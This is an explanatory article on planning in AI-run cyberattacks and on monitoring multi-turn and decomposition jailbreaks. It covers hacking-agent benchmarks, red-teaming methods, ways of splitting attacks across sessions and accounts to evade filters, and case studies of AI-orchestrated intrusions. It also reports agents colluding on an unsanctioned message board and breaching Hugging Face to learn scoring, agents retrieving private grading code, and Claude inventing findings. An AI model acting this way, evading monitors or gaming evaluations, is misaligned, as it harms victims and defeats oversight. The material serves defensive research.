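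Before testing CheckMate, Wang and colleagues compared existing systems on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no special hacking scaffold. It got further than four systems built for hacking, including PentestGPT, which stores its plan as a tree. Those systems rarely got past the fourth of 11 milestones (having a method of exploitation ready), while Claude Code often reached the seventh (an interactive session on the target).

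Each purpose-built system used the strongest model it supported, so the comparison reflects differences in both scaffolds and models. The scaffold still mattered. Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 in another general-purpose agent and Claude Code with OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, and neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness in any application.

Even the best combination planned erratically. Claude Code would start looking for an exploit in one place, switch to another, download a script and then abandon it for an unrelated target. CheckMate, which adds the planner, raised success by more than 20%, and 88% of its attempts reached the seventh milestone. On 20 tasks that both systems completed, it took 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68 on average, less than half Claude Code's time and cost. It was also more consistent than Claude Code, which failed to solve about a quarter of the tasks on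 all three attempts.

Some of this gain may come from CheckMate's library of specialised tools and command templates rather than from planning. Each target was a single application, so the results provide little evidence about long attacks across many machines.

In *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*, a January 2026 post, Anthropic compared two of its models on that longer kind of attack, using a simulation of the 2017 Equifax data breach. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Sonnet 3.5 could complete the simulation only with Incalmo. With only a command line and standard tools, it misdiagnosed the situation and gave up. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in some attempts with the standard tools alone, going from reconnaissance to finding a vulnerability, exploiting it, moving to other machines and copying out the data. But on most of the networks, it could not succeed without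 Incalmo.

Better planning may not fully explain the improvement. botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised a publicised vulnerability and wrote working code to exploit it without looking anything up. A model that exploits a weakness on its first try fills less of its context with output and has fewer dead ends to back out of, so it can follow a plan for longer even if it is no better at making one.

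The AI Security Institute's results show how quickly models improved during 2026. Its first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, simulate small, undefended company networks to which the attacker already has access. The Last Ones takes 32 steps. Zero Energy, the newest range, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in.

| Reported in | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
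|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
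| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April figure comes from Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, which also reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The May figures are from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models would probably improve with more. That limit is nearly 2,000 times the context that Sonnet 4 had built up in the cluttered attack. With that many tokens, a model can also take many wrong turns and still finish, so completing all 32 steps doesn't prove that it had a good plan from the start.

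The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found attack paths in Zero Energy that its designers had not put there on purpose. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, no security team was watching, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress still surprised the institute.

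GPT-6.2 Astra already had a 100% success rate on Zero Energy, so a planner could not have raised it. A planner might have made the attack faster or cheaper, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 on single applications. To measure a planner's effect, researchers would have to run the same model with and without one, keeping the tools and token limit the same, on a network the model does not always defeat. Sonnet 4.5 is the newest model for which these studies come close to making that comparison, and by late 2026 it was far behind the best models.

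Planners may stay useful longest for cheaper models. In Singer and colleagues' tests, small models with Incalmo did better than large ones without it. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker on a small budget might benefit from adding a planner to an open model.

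### What is left for a defender to see

A network's defender sees an attacker's scans, logins and file transfers but cannot see its architecture. This activity can look much the same whether the plan came from a separate program or from the model that issued the commands. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 had no external planner, yet its actions fell into clear stages.

The network itself imposes some of that order. In the Equifax simulation, an attacker had to find login details on a web server before it could reach the databases. HPTSA, Bounty Hunter or a single model would all have to do the same. A defender can reason about such prerequisites without knowing how the attacker makes decisions.

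An external planner may make an attacker's habits easier to recognise. CheckMate builds most commands from fixed templates and avoids repeating itself. Claude Code alone might scan every port on a machine in one session, the 1,000 most common in another, and its own list in a third. If planning moves inside the model, attacks could be harder to detect for a defender that looks for familiar command sequences, though Wang and colleagues did not test either system against a defender.

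Explicit planners can vary their behaviour too. Bounty Hunter can pick actions at random, favouring those with higher scores, and may take some unrelated to its goal. It can also multiply each score by d^w, where d measures how easy the action is to detect and w is a setting. In one test, it had two ways to collect the same information, a conspicuous one with d at 2 and a quieter one with d at 1.27. With w at 1, the conspicuous method scored 802 and the quieter one 509. With w at −1, the quieter method scored higher, at 316 to 201. The next step in the plan was the same in both cases, but it would have left different traces in the defender's logs.

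It is hard to judge from these ranges how visible the stages of an attack are in practice. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so the ranges gave models no incentive to hide their activity. Intrusions by criminals and states provide better evidence of how visible the stages are.

The plan may be visible to whoever runs the model. In HPTSA, the planner and the manager pass their instructions as text, which a company hosting the model could read. A single model may write out its plan as it reasons, or may never state one. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on its own computers, neither the company that made the model nor the defender can read this text.

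## When an attack on a chatbot is planned across many turns, must the defence read the whole exchange?

A company that hosts a chatbot can read every message users send, so it sees far more of an attacker's activity than a network's defender does. The company can still miss an attack spread over several messages, because many safety filters judge each message on its own. Filters with a memory of earlier messages catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms. Most of the gain seems to come from the memory. Explicitly instructing a filter to work out the user's intent added little in the experiment that best separates the two effects. Even a perfect understanding of every message is not enough if an attacker divides the work among accounts that the company can't connect.

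### Red teaming as a series of decisions

Red teaming a language model means attacking it with permission to find harmful requests that it answers but should refuse. Researchers call a successful attack a jailbreak. Many automated red-teaming tools treat each message as a separate attempt. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) instead models the whole conversation as a Markov decision process.

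The state s_t is the conversation so far, and the action a_t is the attacker's next message. The target model answers with a reply v_t, and the next state is the old conversation with both added. The reward depends on how harmful the reply is. As in the simulated networks, the reward comes late, because the first few answers may be harmless even in an attack that later succeeds. Belaire and colleagues therefore divide the work:

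- The planner reads the conversation and the harmful goal, then writes a guide, a short text that sets the approach for the next message.
- The executor reads the conversation and the guide, then writes the message token by token. Only the planner receives the goal.

Both levels learn by proximal policy optimisation, the method used for the hybrid attackers in CAGE 4.

The harm score R is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, assigns to the label "unsafe". For each turn, the planner's reward is R(v_t) − R(a_t), the reply's harm score minus that of the attacker's message. A reply that scores 0.9 gives a reward of 0.7 if the message scored 0.2, but only 0.1 if the message scored 0.8. The attacker therefore learns to send messages that look harmless, which a filter on single messages would miss. The planner also takes expected later rewards into account.

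The executor's reward starts from the same difference and adds a term for how closely the message matches the guide. The program divides this reward among tokens by blanking out each token and recalculating the score. The drop is that token's contribution. The program also blanks out pairs and averages the results, because two words sometimes carry the same meaning and removing only one then changes little. It keeps the target's reply fixed throughout, so the token scores reflect how Llama Guard rates the exchange, not how the target would have answered a different message.

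Belaire and colleagues tested the attacker on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if the target gave a harmful reply within five turns. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker succeeded 75.2% of the time. The rate was 31.2% with no planner, 47.0% with an untrained planner, and 40.7% with an untrained executor. The planner evidently mattered here, unlike the learned planner in CAGE 4, whose subgoals the executor ignored. But some of the benefit may come from easier training, because the guides helped stop the executor from settling on one repetitive kind of message.

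In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a layered attacker from four language-model agents, without training any of them for the task. A planner writes up to 50 plans per harmful goal for how the conversation should develop. An attacker follows one plan and writes the messages, a verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrites a message if the score falls. If a plan runs out before the attack succeeds, the planner extends it. Each plan covers a whole conversation, whereas Belaire and colleagues' planner chooses again at every turn.

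In Rahman and colleagues' tests, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of requests against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, and a successful conversation took about four turns. Belaire and colleagues, using a different part of HarmBench, measured only 17.5% for X-Teaming against GPT-4o, even with 30 turns allowed. The success rate also depends heavily on how many plans the attacker may try. Against a Llama model trained to resist multi-turn attacks, Rahman and colleagues raised it from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40. Their figures measure how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, so they don't show how well it plans a single conversation.

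Belaire and colleagues also tested what happens when the target itself can see the earlier messages. They ran each attack against a target that saw only the latest message and against one that saw the whole conversation:

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B, latest message | Llama-3.1-8B, whole conversation | GPT-5.4-mini, latest message | GPT-5.4-mini, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues' layered attacker | 75.2% | 62.5% | 35.0% | 41.0% |
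| X-Teaming | 50.5% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| WildTeaming, which combines known tactics | 65.0% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0% |

Six of the seven rival methods did worse against Llama when it had access to the whole conversation, and none did better against GPT-5.4-mini. The layered attacker did somewhat worse against Llama but better against GPT-5.4-mini. Giving the target the conversation history therefore helps it resist cruder attacks, but an attacker that plans across the conversation can sometimes exploit that history.

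### Why each message can pass while the whole should not

In the attacks above, at least one reply is harmful in itself, so a filter that checks replies can detect it. A decomposition attack has no such reply, because the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the innocent analogy of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration without any single question revealing the robot.

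Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define an attack on a harmful goal h as requests q₁ to q_k that together are enough to achieve h, although no single q_i is. If legitimate users send the same requests, a filter that sees only q_i has to treat both groups alike. Blocking some of these requests at random would stop few attacks. Suppose an attack has seven parts, the median in their data, and the filter blocks 1% of such requests. Even if a single block ended the attack, the filter would stop only 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%, of attacks.

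Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task. They selected 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards split each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%, while the best of four other jailbreak methods reached 18.7%. GPT-5 had answered nearly half of the parts. Splitting gave no advantage over ordinary jailbreaks against models that refused less, such as o3-mini.

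In practice, the parts often carry some trace of the attack they came from. Brown and colleagues report detection as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on single parts of decomposition attacks and 0.71 on jailbreak messages. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, so single parts were still hard to recognise even after that training.

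The model answering the requests is also less likely to stop an attack when it sees only part of it. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models on the same two harmful tasks, splitting the tasks up to different degrees across 1,080 runs. The attack obtained at least half of what it needed in 18.7% of runs when one message contained the whole task, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. The models also refused less often as they saw less of the task. The pattern did not hold for every model, and splitting the task made little difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

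### Is it the memory or the reasoning about intent?

A monitor that reads a whole conversation has two possible advantages over one that reads single messages. It has more evidence, and it can use that evidence to infer the user's goal. To measure these advantages separately, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes a detector tested on the current message alone and on all the user's messages so far. With the history, it wrongly flagged 22% of harmless conversations instead of 51%, and missed 4.2% of harmful ones instead of 6.3%. The detector was the same both times, so the improvement came from the history. But a cruder classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with or without the history, so history doesn't help a detector whose threshold is badly set. In *SpecGuard*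 (2026), using evidence from across turns added 25, 172 and 184 correct detections on three datasets, along with 1, 14 and 5 false alarms.

Pramod and colleagues varied memory and intent separately. They started from *DecomposedHarm*, a collection of split-up agent tasks that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published in 2025 together with lightweight sequential monitors. Those monitors read the growing series of requests and judge, after each one, whether the series serves a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues turned the tasks into 1,165 full conversations between a user and an agent, half of them harmful. They also added prompt injections, attacks in which the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. All three monitors below used the same language model:

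| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | Attacks caught with at most 10% false alarms | First flag at the right time | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, judged on the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Whole conversation, judged on the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Whole conversation, judged on the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |

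Memory raised the AUC on decomposition attacks by 0.048, and asking about intent added 0.008. The second comparison is imperfect because the intent monitor scored every message, while the action monitor scored only the agent's. A monitor that reads the whole conversation may also infer the user's intent without being told to. The result therefore shows that asking explicitly about intent adds little once a capable model has the history, not that intent is irrelevant.

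The intent question also had drawbacks. A flag counted as timely if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The intent monitor usually flagged too early, often at the user's message just before that commitment, and once Pramod and colleagues allowed for this, it did about as well as the action monitor. On prompt injections it performed close to chance, because it looks for a harmful purpose behind the user's tasks and the user in those conversations is innocent. Chen and colleagues' monitors had the same weakness. Their simplest prompt caught 94.4% of decomposition attacks, but its AUC on injections was 0.511.

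Other recent defences add memory and reasoning about intent together, so their results can't show which one helped. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a separate model to detect hidden intent across turns and warn the target model, and reports a 51.2% cut in attack success. *TRACE* (2026) compares two hypotheses about the conversation before choosing a response. *THRD* (2026) uses one component to assess the history and another to check each reply after the model has sent it. A fair test of either would compare it with a plain classifier given the same history.

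Rereading the whole conversation at each new message can also take a lot of computation. Over 20 messages of equal length, a monitor that did this would read the equivalent of 210 messages rather than 20, unless it could reuse earlier work. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that avoids most of this rereading by turning each message into a compact representation and looking back at the details only where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, it produced half as many false alarms as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a better F1 score (0.94), a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. The detector is also hierarchical, but its two layers divide up the reading, and neither models an attacker's planner.

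### Remembering the account

An attacker can defeat a conversation-level monitor by starting a new conversation. A defender can respond by keeping a record for each account, but a busy account soon produces more text than a model can read at once, and most of it has nothing to do with an attack.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored Claude's ability to operate a computer by summarising interactions in two stages. A model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred tokens that record the user's intent and any real-world outcome. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The pattern is needed because a request to click a button could be part of a software test or of a click farm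 that defrauds advertisers. This report sorts possible harms into tiers and cites particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check the evidence.

Reviewers judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Anthropic did not report what share of attacks the system caught or how often it raised false alarms. The system did flag attempts to buy materials for explosives, which were not explicitly on its list of harms. This is an advantage of open-ended summaries over a classifier trained for a fixed set of harms.

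Brown and colleagues tested two kinds of memory in 2025 that take less computation than reading the whole exchange. The first kept an account's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked when half of the requests were harmful, but an attacker could push the evidence out of memory by asking harmless questions. The second gave every request a suspicion score and kept the 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they were. A model then judged the user on those 30 in one further call.

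With this buffer, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B. Both models had the same memory, so the larger one was evidently better at connecting the pieces of an attack. Some kind of reasoning matters here, although the models differ in size and training and the test did not isolate intent. Enough harmless filler still increased false alarms for every classifier.

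Intent may be more useful for deciding which past requests to retrieve. Ordinary search finds requests with similar wording, but the parts of a decomposition attack can be about different subjects. Liao and colleagues trained a small model of 22 million parameters to find past requests that serve the same hidden goal, then passed those requests to a classifier. The model found related requests better than much larger search models did, and each classifier they tried caught more harmful requests with it than with any other trained search model. Because the classifier stayed the same in each comparison, this is evidence that modelling a shared purpose can help when the monitor retrieves past requests.

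Isak and Dressman argue that a defender should track an attacker's capability rather than stated purpose, because an attacker can easily disguise the purpose but still has to obtain the components of the attack. Their system, Magnet, has an expert list the components of each kind of attack. It records each session as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every component the user obtained, and combines the sessions so that repeated components count only once. Magnet flags an account that has accumulated a set fraction of the components of any attack. Harmless filler and repetition can't erase the evidence. The drawback is that nothing ever leaves the record, so a security tester or chemist who uses the service for years could slowly collect the same components for legitimate reasons and be flagged.

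### Work split across accounts and providers

Account-level memory also fails if the attacker opens more accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Its structure was similar to that of a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators split their work into innocent-looking tasks. An open-weight model held the overall goal and gave narrow tasks to GPT-5.2 agents, each of which saw only its own task. The open-weight model could solve none of the chosen hacking exercises alone but solved 37% to 40% with this help. It can run on the attacker's own computer, and the company hosting GPT-5.2 then sees only the agents carrying out the narrow tasks.

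The monitor scores each request for suspicion, places it in a cluster of similar requests from all users, and calls a second model only when the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough. For about 99% of traffic, the extra delay was negligible. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing at least one request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. To catch 85% of attacks, the ordinary monitor had to disrupt 9% of harmless conversations. The new one had to disrupt 4.3%, which would be 43,000 a day on a service with a million harmless conversations daily.

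Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could split an attack across clusters, and the researchers revised the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of an attack across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose over the first few thousand tokens, then levelled off, so reading further back in one long conversation may help less than finding a related one.

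Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, are much less optimistic. They built 91 harmful programming tasks that need 365 separate pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. They allowed a defence to refuse at most 1% of these legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The best practical defence within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. An adaptation of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor blocked nothing at the setting these limits permitted.

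Sun and colleagues also prove a limit for an ideal defender that knows exactly what every request provides but not who will combine the answers. If each attacker request looks just like the legitimate requests for the same piece, and the attacker gets one attempt, the lowest possible success rate is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

Here B is the expected number of legitimate requests the defender blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In the simplest case, each of the 365 pieces has one legitimate request. Stopping all 91 tasks means blocking one piece of each, so D is 91, or about 25% of the legitimate requests. If the defender refuses only 1% of legitimate requests, B is 3.65 and at least 96% of attacks still succeed.

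The attacker's requests differ from legitimate ones in what someone later does with the answers, which the requests don't contain, so this limit has little to do with how well the defender reads. Five of the eight scoring methods the researchers tested were very good at telling relevant requests from unrelated ones, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99. But once the researchers had removed a telltale phrase from the legitimate requests, all eight were close to chance at telling the attacker's requests from the matching legitimate ones. A hypothetical defender that knew who was combining the answers could stop every attack without refusing any legitimate user.

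The two studies differ mainly in their harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and web tasks, and their monitor could pick out a hacking exercise against that background. Sun and colleagues added legitimate users who needed exactly the same things as the attacker. Nobody knows how common such users are on a real service, and their number would make a large difference. When Sun and colleagues included only one matching legitimate request for each attacker request, one practical defence cut the attacker's success rate on a new set of tasks to 40%, but the rate rose to 84% when the attacker could try five times.

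Stable accounts help the defence more than reading the conversation more carefully. If legitimate users return through recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, the ideal defender can stop every attack limited to one attempt by refusing about 0.8% of legitimate requests. But with 16 attempts, the attacker succeeds 92% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest measures that link accounts or make new ones harder to obtain, such as payment, reputation and limits on the number of requests, or tighter control over what users can do with the output. Each of these measures makes access harder for some legitimate users.

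Privacy limits how far a company can take this. Account-level monitoring means keeping and analysing the records of people who have done nothing wrong, and linking accounts requires still more information about them. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations, and uses the summaries partly so that staff don't have to read large amounts of unflagged traffic. False alarms add to the intrusion. When Pramod and colleagues had monitors judge the agent's action, most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

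An attacker can also split the attack among several companies' chatbots and run some parts on an open-weight model on their own computer. No single company then has the whole exchange, even if it reads all its own traffic. If the companies pooled their records, they would extend the same privacy problem to every user of every service involved.

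## Do real AI-run intrusions have a layered structure, and can defenders see it?

The best-documented AI-run intrusions had layers, with people at the top. These people chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps, software divided the work into tasks, and AI agents did most of the tasks. By November 2026, Google had found a system that discovered and exploited weaknesses without human approval, but its strategy was so simple that a defender would have had little to infer. The owners of the attacked networks could see what the agents did, and the companies hosting the models could read some of the instructions behind those actions, but neither could see a whole campaign.

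### Who decided what in GTG-1002

The most detailed account of an AI-run intrusion is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored it.

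The attackers divided the decisions as follows:

- People chose the targets. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to copy out.
- An orchestrator, built around Claude, split each attack into technical tasks, kept track of progress and moved the attack from one stage to the next.
- Sub-agents, which also ran on Claude, carried out tasks such as scanning, testing credentials and extracting data.

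Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, based on the pattern and speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the longer tasks had the longer reviews, people accounted for about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples.

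In those few minutes, people made the decisions that determined everything else, so their share of the work is a poor measure of their control. Still, Claude did more than choose the next command. It worked out which credentials opened which systems and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People set the final goal and decided when an attack could move to the next stage, but much of the strategy within a stage came from Claude.

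Anthropic's account is less clear about what did the planning between human approvals. It describes Claude as the system that broke attacks into tasks, but also as an execution engine inside a larger program whose logic managed the stages. These descriptions could both be true if ordinary code fixed the order of the stages and Claude filled in the tasks. In that case, attacks on different targets would have followed much the same sequence, and studying one would have helped a defender anticipate the next.

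Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False reports are a particular problem in a layered attacker because the planner relies on the executor's results, so one invented password can make the next several tasks fail.

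### The attacks of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's way of working had by then spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

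One of these cases is GTG-20006, an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI-driven workflows developed its tools, set up its servers, sent phishing emails and monitored for successful break-ins. The human operator intervened mainly to revise the workflows' instructions. But Anthropic writes that the AI moved through victims' networks under the attacker's direction.

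GTG-20006's agents also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, they rebuilt and retested the malware until it passed. This resembles one of Sutton and colleagues' options, with a passed test as its termination condition. A new detection rule triggers another round of rebuilding but doesn't change the attacker's strategy. Anthropic thinks such attackers could, at least in theory, get round new rules faster than defenders can write them. If so, defenders need to recognise something that changes more slowly than the malware, such as what the attacker does once inside.

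CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool, divides an attack among far more agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes its use in October 2026, as reconstructed by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division. The tool's 44 agents handled different parts of the work, from reconnaissance to data theft and report writing. In a short period, the attackers subjected at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, to what TrendAI calls "validation activity", which does not necessarily mean that they broke in.

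The attackers divided the labour finely, among 44 agents, but this does not show how well the work was planned, because that many agents could follow one fixed procedure. TrendAI found a report in the same format for each of the 19 organisations and attributes this to a structured process run by the platform, which suggests that the attacks followed a common procedure.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes exploit_agent, the system that came closest to running without people. It continuously compares the code of popular web software before and after each security patch, infers the flaw from the changes, then drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. Victim data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

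News reports differ on how much of the attack exploit_agent automated. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes only the conversion of patches into exploits as running without people. Google said attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" (quoted in Otto, 2026), which is closer to Riley's account. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked sites, and neither reporter shows that the agents ran those unaided.

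Even the narrower claim marks a change, because two months earlier Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack pipeline in use. But the designers took people out of the process by fixing the strategy in advance, not by handing it to a more capable planner. As far as the published description shows, that strategy is to attack whatever has just received a patch. A website's owner could predict such an attack from the patch announcement, without inferring anything from the logs.

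The cases differ in who or what made each kind of decision:

| Case | Choice of targets | Order of the steps | People's part during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Orchestrator built around Claude | Approving exploitation, use of credentials and data theft |
| GTG-20006 | People, with AI building target lists for phishing | AI workflows following written instructions | Mainly revising the instructions |
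| CyberStrikeAI | Unclear | Platform with 44 agents | Unclear |
| exploit_agent | Unclear | Fixed cycle that starts with a patch | None in finding and exploiting flaws |

Written instructions also guided an attack that Google investigated in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared playbooks. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. The playbooks apparently contained much of the plan before the agents started.

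### Was there a planner in the Hugging Face break-in?

Agents can also coordinate without an orchestrator. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

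Agents that share a message board don't need a single planner. One agent can post what it has found, another can build on it, and the group can carry out a long plan that no agent had at the start. OpenAI described a similar case that month on its own research computers, where five agents used other agents' work to run commands and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, November 2026).

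Despite the number of participants, a few agents may have set the direction for hundreds of others. To find out, an investigator would have to trace which agent first proposed each step and how many followed. The answer matters to a defender because shutting down a planner can stop a group that depends on it, but a group that shares its findings can continue after losing any one member. For a group that shares its findings, the board would be the best thing to monitor or cut off. The incident also differs from the espionage cases in that, as Otto notes, it did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

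### What a list of techniques leaves out

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested whether defenders can recognise a well-orchestrated attacker by the range of techniques it uses. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, matched the activity to ATT&CK techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

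GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but its list of techniques was unremarkable. It used 30, compared with a median of 16. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of its variation. Attackers' technical skill correlated about as weakly with the score (r = 0.28) after the researchers removed skill from the score itself.

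Anthropic created the risk score, which adds up ratings of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact, using the company's classifiers and both internal and public intelligence. The researchers designed it to rank cases for attention, not to predict whether an attack will succeed. A weak correlation could therefore mean that breadth is a poor sign of danger, or that the score measures something other than danger. An attack carried out mostly by AI will also tend to score highly on the model's contribution, so GTG-1002's perfect score is not independent evidence that orchestration made it more harmful.

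The tasks attackers used the model for were more informative than the number of techniques they used. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Some of that gap may also come from the scoring itself, because Guru and colleagues list such movement among the activities with the highest risk weight. They attribute GTG-1002's exceptional score to the way it linked techniques into a continuous operation. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of one campaign, and their correlations cover skill and breadth but include no measure of orchestration.

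ATT&CK could not record that difference. Version 18, which the study used, had no identifiers for an AI running successive stages of an attack, changing course in real time or acting without human intervention. MITRE split the defence-evasion tactic in April 2026, but this did not address the gap. In June, Anthropic wrote that the identifiers still did not exist and that it was discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could change.

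The researchers recorded 13,873 actions by matching activity to existing categories, so the fact that every action fitted one is weak evidence that the categories are adequate. A human team working for a month and a group of agents working for an afternoon could produce identical lists.

A new identifier might not help network owners, who cannot directly see what is directing an attack. Model providers sometimes can, and a common label would let them report orchestration in terms that other defenders could search for. It might also encourage network owners to record the speed and sequence of actions as well as their type.

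### What each observer can see

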